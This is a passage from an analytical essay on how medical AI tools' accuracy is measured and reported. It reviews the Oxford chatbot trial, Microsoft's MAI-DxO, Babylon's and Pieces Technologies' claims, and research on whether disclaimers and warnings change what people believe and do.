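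| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking with a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the level of care about as well as the control group did but were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

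"95% accurate" was a generous description even of the models working without users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model could improve its chances by naming several. The models alone were right about what to do next only 56.3% of the time on average, and that question matters more to someone at home.

The conversations account for part of the remaining loss. The models mentioned a relevant condition much less often when they had to rely on what participants typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the participant supplied more symptoms later. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

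The larger loss came afterwards, when participants left about half of the correct suggestions they received out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. One model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, to someone in the UK. Two people described the cinema headache to GPT-4o in very similar words, but it told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues count this as inconsistency, which seems a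 little harsh, because only the person correctly told to seek emergency care had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important clue to bleeding around the brain. But the other person had no way of knowing how much that detail mattered, and the model could have asked.

The trial is an imperfect guide to real life. People were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone who really has a terrible headache may describe it more or less fully. The marking was also strict. A participant who chose the emergency department when the doctors had chosen urgent primary care was marked wrong. And because the NHS website is a good source, chatbots might compare better in a country without a similar site.

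A larger limit is the age of the software. Newer models have superseded all three, and Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance. They expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them will make better decisions. There is some reason to doubt it, because the models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well participants did with them. Exam scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to participant scores below 20%. So 34.5% should not be quoted as the accuracy of a chatbot in late 2026, and a better exam score does not show that the problem is solved.

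### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* with much stronger results. Its system, MAI-DxO, found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

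*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the study worked. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and must decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A single LLM plays a panel of five doctors, who rank the likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, watch the cost and check the work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. The LLM on its own focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis.

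This is a much better test of diagnosis than an exam. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King of Microsoft AI said in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026). But in the 2025 version, MAI-DxO questioned another LLM instead of a patient. That LLM had the complete case file, answered each question from it in clinical language, and invented a plausible result for any test the file didn't include. It seems to have done this well, since a panel of physicians reviewed 508 of its answers and flagged only eight as possibly inappropriate. Unlike real patients, though, it never forgot a symptom, misunderstood a question or left out an embarrassing detail such as the hand sanitiser.

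The Oxford trial gives a reason to take that seriously. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with an LLM playing the patient, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. They also did well in different scenarios from the real participants. Microsoft's simulation had a different purpose, and its system asks for the information it needs, which might well prevent some of the failures at Oxford. Only a test with patients can settle that, and Microsoft plans one with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

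The choice of comparison also changes the size of the claim a great deal.

| Version and cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, hard cases, physicians without references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 |
| 2026, hard cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
| 2026, hard cases, physicians with references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| 2026, more typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

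King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, told the public that the system's rate was "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". That was true, but the group was 21 generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and the researchers had forbidden them to look anything up because the answers were online. In practice, such doctors would consult a reference work or refer the patient to a specialist. For someone with an ordinary problem who is choosing between a tool and an ordinary doctor, the emergency cases are the closest match, and 1.7 is still a large advantage.

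None of the *New England Journal* cases involved a healthy person or a harmless complaint, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives. A system that suspects a rare disease in everyone would do well on cases chosen for their rare diseases. The man with the tight chest most likely has heartburn, and MAI-DxO's score on hard cases doesn't show how often it would recognise heartburn.

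### What each study entitles a maker to say

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different things.

| | Oxford trial | Microsoft study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a level of care and name relevant conditions | Find the diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests |
| Cases | Ten invented everyday problems | 304 very hard published cases and a set of more typical emergency cases |
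| Who supplied the facts | Members of the public | A simulation with access to the case file |
| Comparison | People using searches, websites or their own knowledge | Individual physicians |
| Version | Three models from 2024, now superseded | MAI-DxO, 2026 |
| Errors | All groups tended to underestimate urgency | False positives unknown for the hard cases |

The Oxford trial supports telling a patient something like: "In 2024, people who used chatbots for invented medical problems chose the right level of care about as often as people who searched online. Those chatbots are out of date, but leaving out symptoms can still lead to a wrong answer." The warning about symptoms is inferred from how the conversations in the trial failed, not measured in new models. The inference is reasonable because no model can use information it isn't given.

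A patient could learn from the Microsoft study that the system found the right diagnosis much more often than individual physicians in simulated cases, and that patients didn't use it themselves in the test. It would be wrong to tell users of Copilot Health, Microsoft's consumer product, that it is 83% accurate, because that figure is for MAI-DxO, working on particular cases with a source that supplied information very readily. Microsoft would have to test Copilot Health with the people who use it before it could give them an accuracy figure for it.

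### Babylon's comparison with doctors

Babylon, a private GP company that also served NHS patients, announced in 2018 that its app could give clinical advice "on par" with doctors. According to Pulse's *Babylon claims its in-app clinical advice is ‘on par’ with GPs*, its software scored 81% on questions from the exam that trainee GPs take, while doctors averaged 72% between 2013 and 2018. The Royal College of General Practitioners called the claim "dubious" because Babylon had used revision questions that did not necessarily match the range and standard of the exam. If the college was right, the software's test was different from the doctors' and may have been easier, so the nine-point gap means very little.

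Babylon's other test was closer to practice. Four GPs played the patients in 100 written cases. MobiHealthNews' *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam* reports that the software scored 80% for accuracy, while seven experienced doctors scored between 64% and 94%. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the software scored 98% on conditions common in primary care, while the doctors scored between 52% and 99%. Its "safety" score was 97%, compared with the doctors' average of 93.1%.

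These figures are less impressive than they sound. A range shows only the best and worst scores among the seven doctors, so a reader can't tell whether the software's 80% was above or below their average. At least one doctor beat the software by 14 points. If "safe" means never recommending too little care, a program can score 100% by sending everyone to hospital, so the safety score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the software sent people for care they didn't need.

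Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics, reviewed the design within days in *Paper Review* (Coiera, 2018), and later wrote to *The Lancet* with Wong and Hamish Fraser. They argued that Babylon had not offered convincing evidence that its system could outperform doctors "in any realistic situation", and that it might do significantly worse. Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* reports that one of their objections was that doctors, not lay users, had entered the data. The Oxford trial, which tested a different kind of software, later showed how much it can matter who enters the data.

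The letter showed that nobody knew whether Babylon's symptom checker was better or worse than a doctor. Undark reports that, by the company's count, people had used the checker more than 1.7 million times by the end of 2019. It would have been fair to tell those people something like, "In 100 written cases presented by doctors, this program was more accurate than some GPs and less accurate than others. That test did not involve patients." The test supported that description, though it is much less attractive than "on par with doctors".

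### Pieces and the one-in-100,000 error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised error rates of under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations (false or misleading outputs) and under 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. According to the Texas Attorney General's press release, at least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time, and the office's investigators concluded that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate".

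The two advertised rates are the same, since 0.001% is 1 in 100,000. A hospital could learn more from both rates than from one only if it knew how a critical error differs from a severe one.

A hospital would also need to know whether Pieces was counting errors per summary or per statement. Suppose a summary contains 20 statements and the hospital produces 1,000 summaries a day. A rate of 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about one every 100 days, while 1 per 100,000 statements would mean about one every five days.

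Demonstrating a rate this low also requires checking many outputs. If reviewers check *n* outputs and find no severe errors, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To support "less than 1 in 100,000", Pieces would need reviewers to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors, and the reviewers would have to be good enough to notice one. Automated checks could cover that many, but the claim would then depend on how reliably those checks detect severe errors.

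Pieces and the state settled in September 2024. Under the agreement, any metric in the company's advertising must come with "the meaning or definition of such metric" (Troutman Pepper, 2024) and an explanation of how the company calculated it. This requirement lasts five years (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). Pieces may instead use an independent auditor (Goodwin, *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement*, 2024). It must also tell customers about the models and training data behind its products, their intended purpose, their known limits and risks, and ways people might misuse them (HIPAA Journal).

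Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no money. According to Healthcare Dive, the company still considers its error rate accurate. No court decided who was right. The dispute might never have arisen if the advertisement had included the definitions and the method, because hospitals could have judged the error rate for themselves.

A patient can't do much with a formula for severe hallucinations, but might reasonably be reassured that an outside auditor had checked the result. A hospital needs both the formula and the audit. An auditor can confirm that Pieces calculated the result correctly, but if "severe" leaves out a missing allergy, the nurse who relies on the summary has to know that.

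### Understating what a tool can do

Regulators and critics mostly worry about exaggerated claims, but underestimating a tool can also harm people. Someone who wrongly believes a tool is useless may ignore it when it is right, so the argument from non-deception also applies to underestimation.

Applying old results to new software can understate a tool's ability. When the Oxford trial came out, Rebecca Payne, its lead medical practitioner, warned patients in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that "asking a large language model about their symptoms can be dangerous". It can be, but her warning covered all LLMs, and the trial had tested only three, all from 2024. The warning also leaves out that participants with chatbots chose the right level of care about as often as those without, so on that measure the trial gave patients no reason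 to prefer a search engine. The trial better supports a warning about using chatbots to identify conditions, because participants with chatbots did worse at that than those without.

Leaving out the comparison can make an excellent tool look poor. MAI-DxO got 17% of the hard cases wrong, but physicians with references got 64% wrong. An April 2026 study in *Science* led by Arjun Manrai also found that an LLM outperformed physicians across a range of clinical reasoning tasks, some of which used data from real emergency patients, according to Harvard Medical School's *AI and the Future of Medicine*. The warning "AI can make mistakes" is true, but a patient who reads only that will probably assume that doctors make fewer. It would be just as wrong to tell patients that the software will answer their questions better than their own doctor, since both studies tested how the systems reasoned from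 clinical information, and neither shows how well patients would do with them at home.

Figures about false alarms need particular care. In the skin cancer example, the maker could truthfully say that 92% of the app's alarms are false, and many people would then ignore an alarm. Yet an alarm means the chance of cancer is 8% rather than 1%, which is plenty of reason to see a doctor. In the invented chest pain test, 45 of the 140 people advised to call an ambulance needed one. If the man gets that advice and then reads that two in three of these warnings are false alarms, he may well wait until morning, even though there is a one in three chance that he is having an emergency.

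## General disclaimers: how common they are and what they do

A general disclaimer takes one line and fits any answer, whereas an accuracy figure requires a study to produce and several sentences to explain. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* that popular LLM products still rely largely on general disclaimers. They compared one with fuller explanations of the risks.

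### "I am not a doctor", "see a doctor" and "this may be wrong"

Discussions of disclaimers often lump together three sentences that would help the man with the tight chest in different ways.

"I am not a doctor" describes a chatbot's qualifications but not how often it is wrong. Qualifications are a poor guide to accuracy, since Microsoft's diagnostic system isn't a doctor either and still outperformed physicians on simulated cases. "This may be wrong" is a warning about the chatbot's reliability in general, not about the particular answer. "See a doctor" is a referral, which is medical advice and can itself be mistaken. A patient having a heart attack needs an ambulance, and a suggestion to see his doctor could delay treatment by hours. Still, a patient can act on a referral without forming any opinion of the chatbot.

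An answer can contain one of these sentences without the others, so any count of "disclaimers" depends heavily on which ones the researchers included.

### How often they appear

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted only disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor", not advice to consult a doctor. They collected 500 common health questions from search engines and medical websites, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. They also used 1,500 images, split equally among mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. In early 2025 they put each question and image three times to models released between 2022 and 2025, and searched the answers for phrases such as "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

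The 2022 model included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers to the questions. The share fell to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025. For the images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

The decline is clear, but some of the figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. The starting figure for questions comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 1.05% for images is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown, in which one of the four 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, put a disclaimer on 27% of its answers about mammograms, 69% about chest X-rays and 26% about skin. A plain average of the four models' rates is about 10%, so the 1.05% is either a mistake or a different kind of average.

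Disclaimers were also rare on some of the topics where a wrong answer is most dangerous. Across all years, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and 12.6% of answers about mental health, but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about medicines and their interactions.

Sharma and colleagues could not establish why disclaimers declined, because the companies don't publish how they design these features. Pat Pataranutaporn, who worked on the study of people's trust in inaccurate medical answers, suggests a commercial motive. He told O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, that dropping disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice and so increases use. The companies may well hope so, but this assumes that disclaimers worry people. Developers may also have thought disclaimers less necessary as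 the models improved. Among the models that read images, the more accurate ones tended to add fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64).

More recent models still refer people to professionals most of the time. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, tested 41 models from eight developers on mental health. They wrote 19 short cases, most about a disorder such as depression or panic disorder, in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. They paired each version with each of five requests for a recommendation, and every model answered every combination three times, which produced 35,055 answers. Another LLM judged whether each answer advised consulting a professional, and whether it stated that the model was an AI, not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice.

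By that count, 85% of answers advised seeing a professional and 11% carried a disclaimer. The 85% may be somewhat high, because in a sample judged by both people and the LLM, people found such advice in 74% of answers and the LLM found it in 85%.

Models gave both disclaimers and advice to see a professional less often when the writer sounded like a clinician. They advised caregivers and patients to see a professional in 95% of answers and gave them a disclaimer in 14%, compared with 66% and 6% for clinicians. It is reasonable not to refer a psychiatrist to a psychiatrist, but the models could infer who was writing only from the wording. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a disorder, while the patient's version named it in only seven. Someone who pastes a hospital letter into a chatbot might therefore get fewer warnings than someone who describes the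 same illness in their own words.

The 41 models put a disclaimer on 11% of their answers on average, but few were close to that figure. Twenty-one did so on fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so on 91%. Without Qwen 3.5 Plus, the average would be about 9%. When people described their own problems, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the three GPT-5.6 models gave a disclaimer in at most 2% of answers, and Grok 4.6 in 40%. All six advised these people to see a professional at least 93% of the time.

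### Why the counts disagree

The increase from 0.97% to 11% does not show that disclaimer use recovered, because Flathers and colleagues asked different questions of different models and recognised disclaimers differently. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) reports a third count, made using another method.

| | Sharma and colleagues | Flathers and colleagues | Reis and colleagues (2026) |
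|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 500 common health questions and 1,500 images | 19 mental health cases in three versions, with five requests | 227 messages that patients had sent to doctors online |
| Models | Released 2022 to 2025 | 41 models, old and new | Four models in use in July 2025 |
| How they recognised a disclaimer | Set phrases and a manual check | An LLM's judgement | An LLM's rating on a scale shared with referrals |
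| Answers with a disclaimer | 26.3% falling to 0.97% for questions | 11% | Not counted separately |
| Answers with a referral | Not counted | 85% | 97% |

Both of the first two studies tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, so comparing its results gives a rough idea of how much the method matters. Sharma and colleagues found a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, while Flathers and colleagues found one in 12% of its answers to patients and 24% to caregivers. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two tests, but much of the gap probably comes from the questions, since describing four months of depression and asking for treatment is different from typing a short query into a search engine.

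Reis and colleagues rated each answer on a five-step scale, from no disclaimer through a general disclaimer to an urgent referral, and recorded only the highest step it reached. An answer with both "I am not a doctor" and "go to the emergency department" counted as an urgent referral, so its disclaimer was not recorded. The scale is better at showing whether referrals match the danger. All four models gave more urgent referrals in response to more urgent messages.

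A count of disclaimers can be misleading on its own. Sharma and colleagues found none in Grok 3's answers, which would make it one of the most reckless models they tested. But in the test by Reis and colleagues, 89% of its answers told the patient to see a professional, many of them urgently. That suggests Grok 3 is less reckless than the count implies, although a referral was usually the natural reply because all the patients in that test had undiagnosed symptoms.

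All three teams accessed the models through developer interfaces, which return only the model's text, rather than through the apps that patients use. In an app, a company can add a notice around that text, as OpenAI did with the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A ChatGPT user in 2025 could therefore have a disclaimer on the screen even if the answer itself contained none.

People may not read a notice even when there is one. According to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Google's AI summaries of health searches showed a disclaimer only after users clicked "Show more", and it appeared below all the additional advice in smaller, lighter type. Even without that obstacle, most readers in the German nutrition experiment seem to have missed the note about AI.

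### Do disclaimers make people doubt wrong advice?

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron showed 115 adults, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a chatbot, three about each of five problems. Ten of the 15 answers were accurate, and seven carried a disclaimer. After each exchange, participants said whether they thought the advice was accurate, whether they would follow it and whether they would seek a second opinion.

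| Wrong advice about | Judged it accurate | Neutral | Judged it inaccurate | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with visual disturbance | 36% | 23% | 42% | No |
| Chest pain | 27% | 31% | 42% | No |
| Rash | 22% | 20% | 58% | No |
| Child with high fever | 17% | 11% | 71% | No |
| Heartburn | 11% | 12% | 77% | Yes |

Participants accepted the wrong advice in 130 of 575 judgements (23%). They did better than the participants who rated GPT-3's answers in the earlier study of trust in inaccurate medical advice, perhaps because some of these errors were easier to spot. But more than half failed to recognise the wrong advice about chest pain, counting those who gave neutral replies.

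In the table, people were least likely to accept the one wrong answer that had a disclaimer, but the disclaimer may not be the reason. That answer told the user to ignore recurring heartburn because it "is never dangerous", which would put many people on their guard with or without a disclaimer. The wrong answer that people accepted most often sounded more sensible. It suggested that a headache with disturbed vision was probably eye strain or dehydration, and recommended rest and water.

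The results on second opinions were mixed. In exchanges with a disclaimer, the share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% for an accurate answer about a rash to 89% for the bad advice about heartburn. Without a disclaimer, it ranged from 41% to about 88%, though the 41% may be an error because the shares published for that exchange cannot add up to 100%. People seem to have responded to the problem and the advice more than to the disclaimer.

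Denecke and Gabarron acknowledge that their design cannot isolate the effect of the disclaimers. They did not test every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimer, and six of the seven disclaimers accompanied accurate answers. Participants all saw the exchanges in the same order and may have grown more suspicious or tired along the way. The two researchers judged the accuracy of the answers themselves, without a clinician. The disclaimers also varied, and some were closer to "see a doctor" than to "I am not a doctor". The study is better evidence that people sometimes accept wrong advice than that disclaimers fail to prevent it.

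Better-controlled experiments exist, but on other subjects. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. They chose economics partly to avoid spreading harmful claims about subjects such as health. In their first experiment, with 603 Americans, one group read the article followed by ChatGPT's own disclaimer about making mistakes. Another group first read a 174-word explanation of why AI can mislead, which covered biased training data and invented claims. A third group read only the article.

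The researchers then measured people's trust in AI and their agreement with the article's claims. The line about mistakes did not significantly change either. The evidence that it left agreement unchanged was moderately strong, but the evidence about trust was weak. The explanation lowered trust in AI, but people who read it agreed with the article about as much as those who had not.

A second experiment, with 620 people, replaced the bare line with a longer explanation. It also tested a short correction, shown after people had read the article, which stated that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory.

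| What people read besides the article | Trust in AI | Agreement with the article |
|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT can make mistakes" | No significant change | No significant change |
| An explanation of why AI misleads | Lower | No significant change |
| A correction of the article | No significant change | Lower |
| The explanation and the correction | Lower | Lower still, and not significantly above that of people who never read the article |

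Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who had read only the explanation were more sceptical but did not know enough economics to find the flaws. Patients are usually in the same position. However, the correction did not work significantly better than the explanation in a direct comparison, so the experiment does not prove that either is better. It also measured agreement, and people may agree with a claim without acting on it.

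Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found a similar split between trust and influence in live conversations. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human", shown above the chat throughout, had no detectable effect on anything they measured. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust slightly, but did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The results do not rule out a small benefit, of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. People who use chatbots for emotional support face this kind of flattery, and a warning may make them trust the chatbot a little less while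 they still believe what it told them.

### Two results in favour of warnings

The best evidence that a fixed disclaimer can improve decisions comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025). In the study, 400 people answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was sometimes wrong, and answered again. For one group, all the advice ended with a reminder to verify it, because the chatbot might not know the user's full situation.

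On the logic questions, people whose first answer differed from the advice switched to wrong advice 44% of the time with the reminder and 56% without it. They switched to right advice 71% of the time with it and 66% without. The first difference was borderline statistically significant and the second was far from significant, but the ratio between following right and wrong advice improved significantly. A selective warning would have roughly this effect, although the same reminder appeared on every answer. On the jars, the reminder did not significantly improve that ratio.

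A likely explanation is that the reminder prompted people to check, which they could do by working through a logic question again but not when estimating beans hidden in the middle of a jar. The man with the tight chest is closer to the people estimating beans, since he cannot examine his own heart. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together is closer to the people answering logic questions, because they can read the leaflet or ring a pharmacist. "Check this with your pharmacist" could therefore be useful where "check important info" is not. However, the study had about 100 people in each group and made many comparisons, so the result on the logic questions needs repeating before anyone bases a policy on it.

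*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) also reports that a warning lowered people's accuracy ratings for content an LLM had invented, but not for genuine content. This is encouraging, but the participants were judging accuracy, while patients usually read an answer to decide what to do.

### What repetition does to a warning

People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Computer security researchers have studied this for years, for example in *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016), which *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on privacy and security warnings and reports that repeated or vague warnings lead to habituation, while warnings that interrupt people may work better but annoy them.

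Alarm fatigue is a related problem, in which people learn to ignore warnings that keep proving unfounded. If a tool is right 95% of the time and its user asks one health question a week, in a year the user will see the disclaimer under about 49 right answers and three wrong ones, and may never find out which were wrong. The user will learn that the disclaimer means nothing. Users will learn this even more readily as the tool gets more accurate, although the remaining errors may be just as dangerous.

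The experiments described so far can hardly detect this, because they lasted minutes. Bo and colleagues' participants saw the reminder on four answers, and the researchers warn that its effect may not last. They expect disclaimers to work best for new users and for tools people use only occasionally. By that reasoning, a disclaimer might help someone who consults a symptom checker once a year more than someone who talks to a chatbot every day.

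Elangovan and colleagues followed people for longer, giving 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension for two weeks. The extension used a second LLM to check each answer. It showed a flag and highlighted the relevant passage only when it detected a problem, such as overconfidence or flattery. Nearly all the users said they had become more aware of the risks, but this did not necessarily lead to clear changes in their behaviour. Making a warning more specific may keep people reading it without changing what they do.

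There is very little evidence for some critics' stronger claim that disclaimers backfire because people take them as a sign of honesty. It comes from *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory study in which 52 people rated short texts about finance, medicine and AI. In open-ended comments, some participants treated the disclaimer as a sign that the system knew its limits, and one said this had increased their confidence, but nobody knows how common that reaction is.

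The study also asked people how much the disclaimer had influenced them, but their ratings are very weak evidence of its effect. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for those who saw one. Moving the disclaimer or printing it in bold made no significant difference to the ratings.

### Should every medical answer carry one?

Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers to be a "non-optional safety feature" of every medical answer. According to *Large language models in nephrology*, some experts want all AI advice to patients to include a reminder to double-check it and a statement that it does not replace professional advice, at least while the technology is new. Their worry is reasonable because models' answers sound authoritative and people sometimes accept wrong advice. A disclaimer also takes almost no effort to add.

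A general disclaimer takes up some of the reader's attention, and a rule that puts one on every answer does so even where the warning is least needed. The same line would appear under an explanation of cholesterol and under a wrong answer about chest pain. A man who asks about tightness in his chest may already have scrolled past it a hundred times. It would also appear under "call an ambulance", where any doubt it raised would do harm.

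Sharma and colleagues partly anticipate this, because they also want disclaimers to adapt to the seriousness of the case and the risk of misunderstanding. Denecke and Gabarron similarly recommend matching the warning to the symptom and pairing it with something the user can do. Both proposals are better than a fixed disclaimer, but a warning that changes with the case is a limitation statement or a referral rather than a general disclaimer, and models already make their referrals more urgent for more urgent problems. A rule could require the adaptive warning without also requiring the fixed disclaimer.

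Under the strictest approach, models would give people only disclaimers and referrals, with no treatment suggestions. Flathers and colleagues think this is probably not the best course for mental health, since people can easily find the same information through a web search. They prefer giving everyone cautious information and frequently auditing what the models recommend.

A mandatory disclaimer could also make matters worse by letting companies feel they have done enough. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that warnings offer "a false sense of protection", and argue for improving how the model behaves. A company is more tempted to stop at a disclaimer if it expects the disclaimer to help it in court.

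The case against putting a disclaimer on every answer is unproven, because nobody has shown how quickly people stop noticing one on a health chatbot. The case for it is weaker, because most of these experiments did not find the effect it relies on. A short notice when someone first uses the tool for health still seems defensible, because new users are the most likely to read it and the argument from autonomy supports telling them even if few change their behaviour.

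A company with millions of users could randomly assign people to see a disclaimer on every answer, only at first use, or only on answers to risky questions, and follow them for several months. Reviewers would have to judge which answers were right, and the company would have to ask people what they did next. If a disclaimer on every answer still made people reject more of the wrong answers after six months, without rejecting many of the right ones, the result would support Sharma and colleagues' proposal, which lacks such evidence.

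## Explaining a tool's limits before people use it

Unlike a general disclaimer, a limitation statement can tell people where to expect errors. The tool's maker can show it when someone first opens the tool, or just before the tool answers a risky kind of question. Research on whether this works is at an early stage, and most of it measures what people think of a tool rather than whether they follow its right answers and reject its wrong ones.

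### Explanations meant to build trust

Researchers at first studied explanations in health tools mainly as a way to raise trust. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) reasoned that symptom checkers could reduce demand on health services only if people followed their advice, and looked for the explanation that would most increase people's trust.

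In one study, 750 UK adults watched a three-minute video of a chatbot questioning a patient with head pain. The chatbot diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head that needs urgent treatment. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw the symptoms that led to the diagnosis, the symptom that would have changed it, or a claim that 8,217 people with the same symptoms had received the same diagnosis.

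The type of explanation made no significant difference to trust in the migraine diagnosis and at most a marginal one for temporal arteritis (p = 0.09). The disease affected trust more than the type of explanation did. Most people already know something about migraine, and Woodcock and colleagues think participants used that knowledge to judge the diagnosis and had little need for an explanation.

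All three explanations gave reasons to believe the diagnosis, but none described how it might be wrong. The figure of 8,217 doesn't show how many people with those symptoms turned out to have something else, even though it sounds like strong evidence. Of the 195 participants who left comments, 59 feared that the program had missed a more serious disease. A limitation statement could have addressed that fear by naming the serious diseases the program can't rule out.

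In *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues (2022) varied the look of a mock medical app. Its screen showed a picture of a doctor, an icon for AI or a plain company logo. They asked 494 American adults without professional medical training about a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes, a typical case of athlete's foot. Participants decided whether he needed professional care or could treat himself. The correct answer was that he could treat himself. The app then contradicted whatever each participant had chosen, and they decided again.

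The picture made no detectable difference. People changed their minds 79% of the time with the picture of the doctor, 76% with the AI icon and 78% with the logo. Even among the 34 people who had said they were 100% certain, 19 changed their minds.

The app contradicted everyone, so it gave wrong advice to the 307 people who had been right and right advice to the 187 who had been wrong. People followed both kinds of advice at almost the same rate. Of those given wrong advice, 235 (77%) followed it, compared with 149 (80%) of those given right advice, and the share with the correct answer fell from 62% to 45%. A needless appointment about athlete's foot does little harm, and one invented case is weak evidence. Still, anyone who writes a limitation statement should expect users to be strongly inclined to follow whatever the tool recommends.

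### What makes a warning useful

Public health researchers have studied warnings for decades, often as "fear appeals", messages that describe a danger to get people to avoid it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled the results of 127 papers and found that such messages generally worked, and worked better when they also told people how to respond. The earlier *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that strong warnings changed behaviour most when they came with a response that people believed in. Strong warnings without such a response produced the most defensive reactions.

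A theory called the extended parallel process model accounts for this pattern. In this theory, people who read a warning judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them (the threat). They also judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If both the threat and the efficacy seem high, they act to control the danger. If the threat seems high but they see no workable response, they control their fear instead, for example by deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

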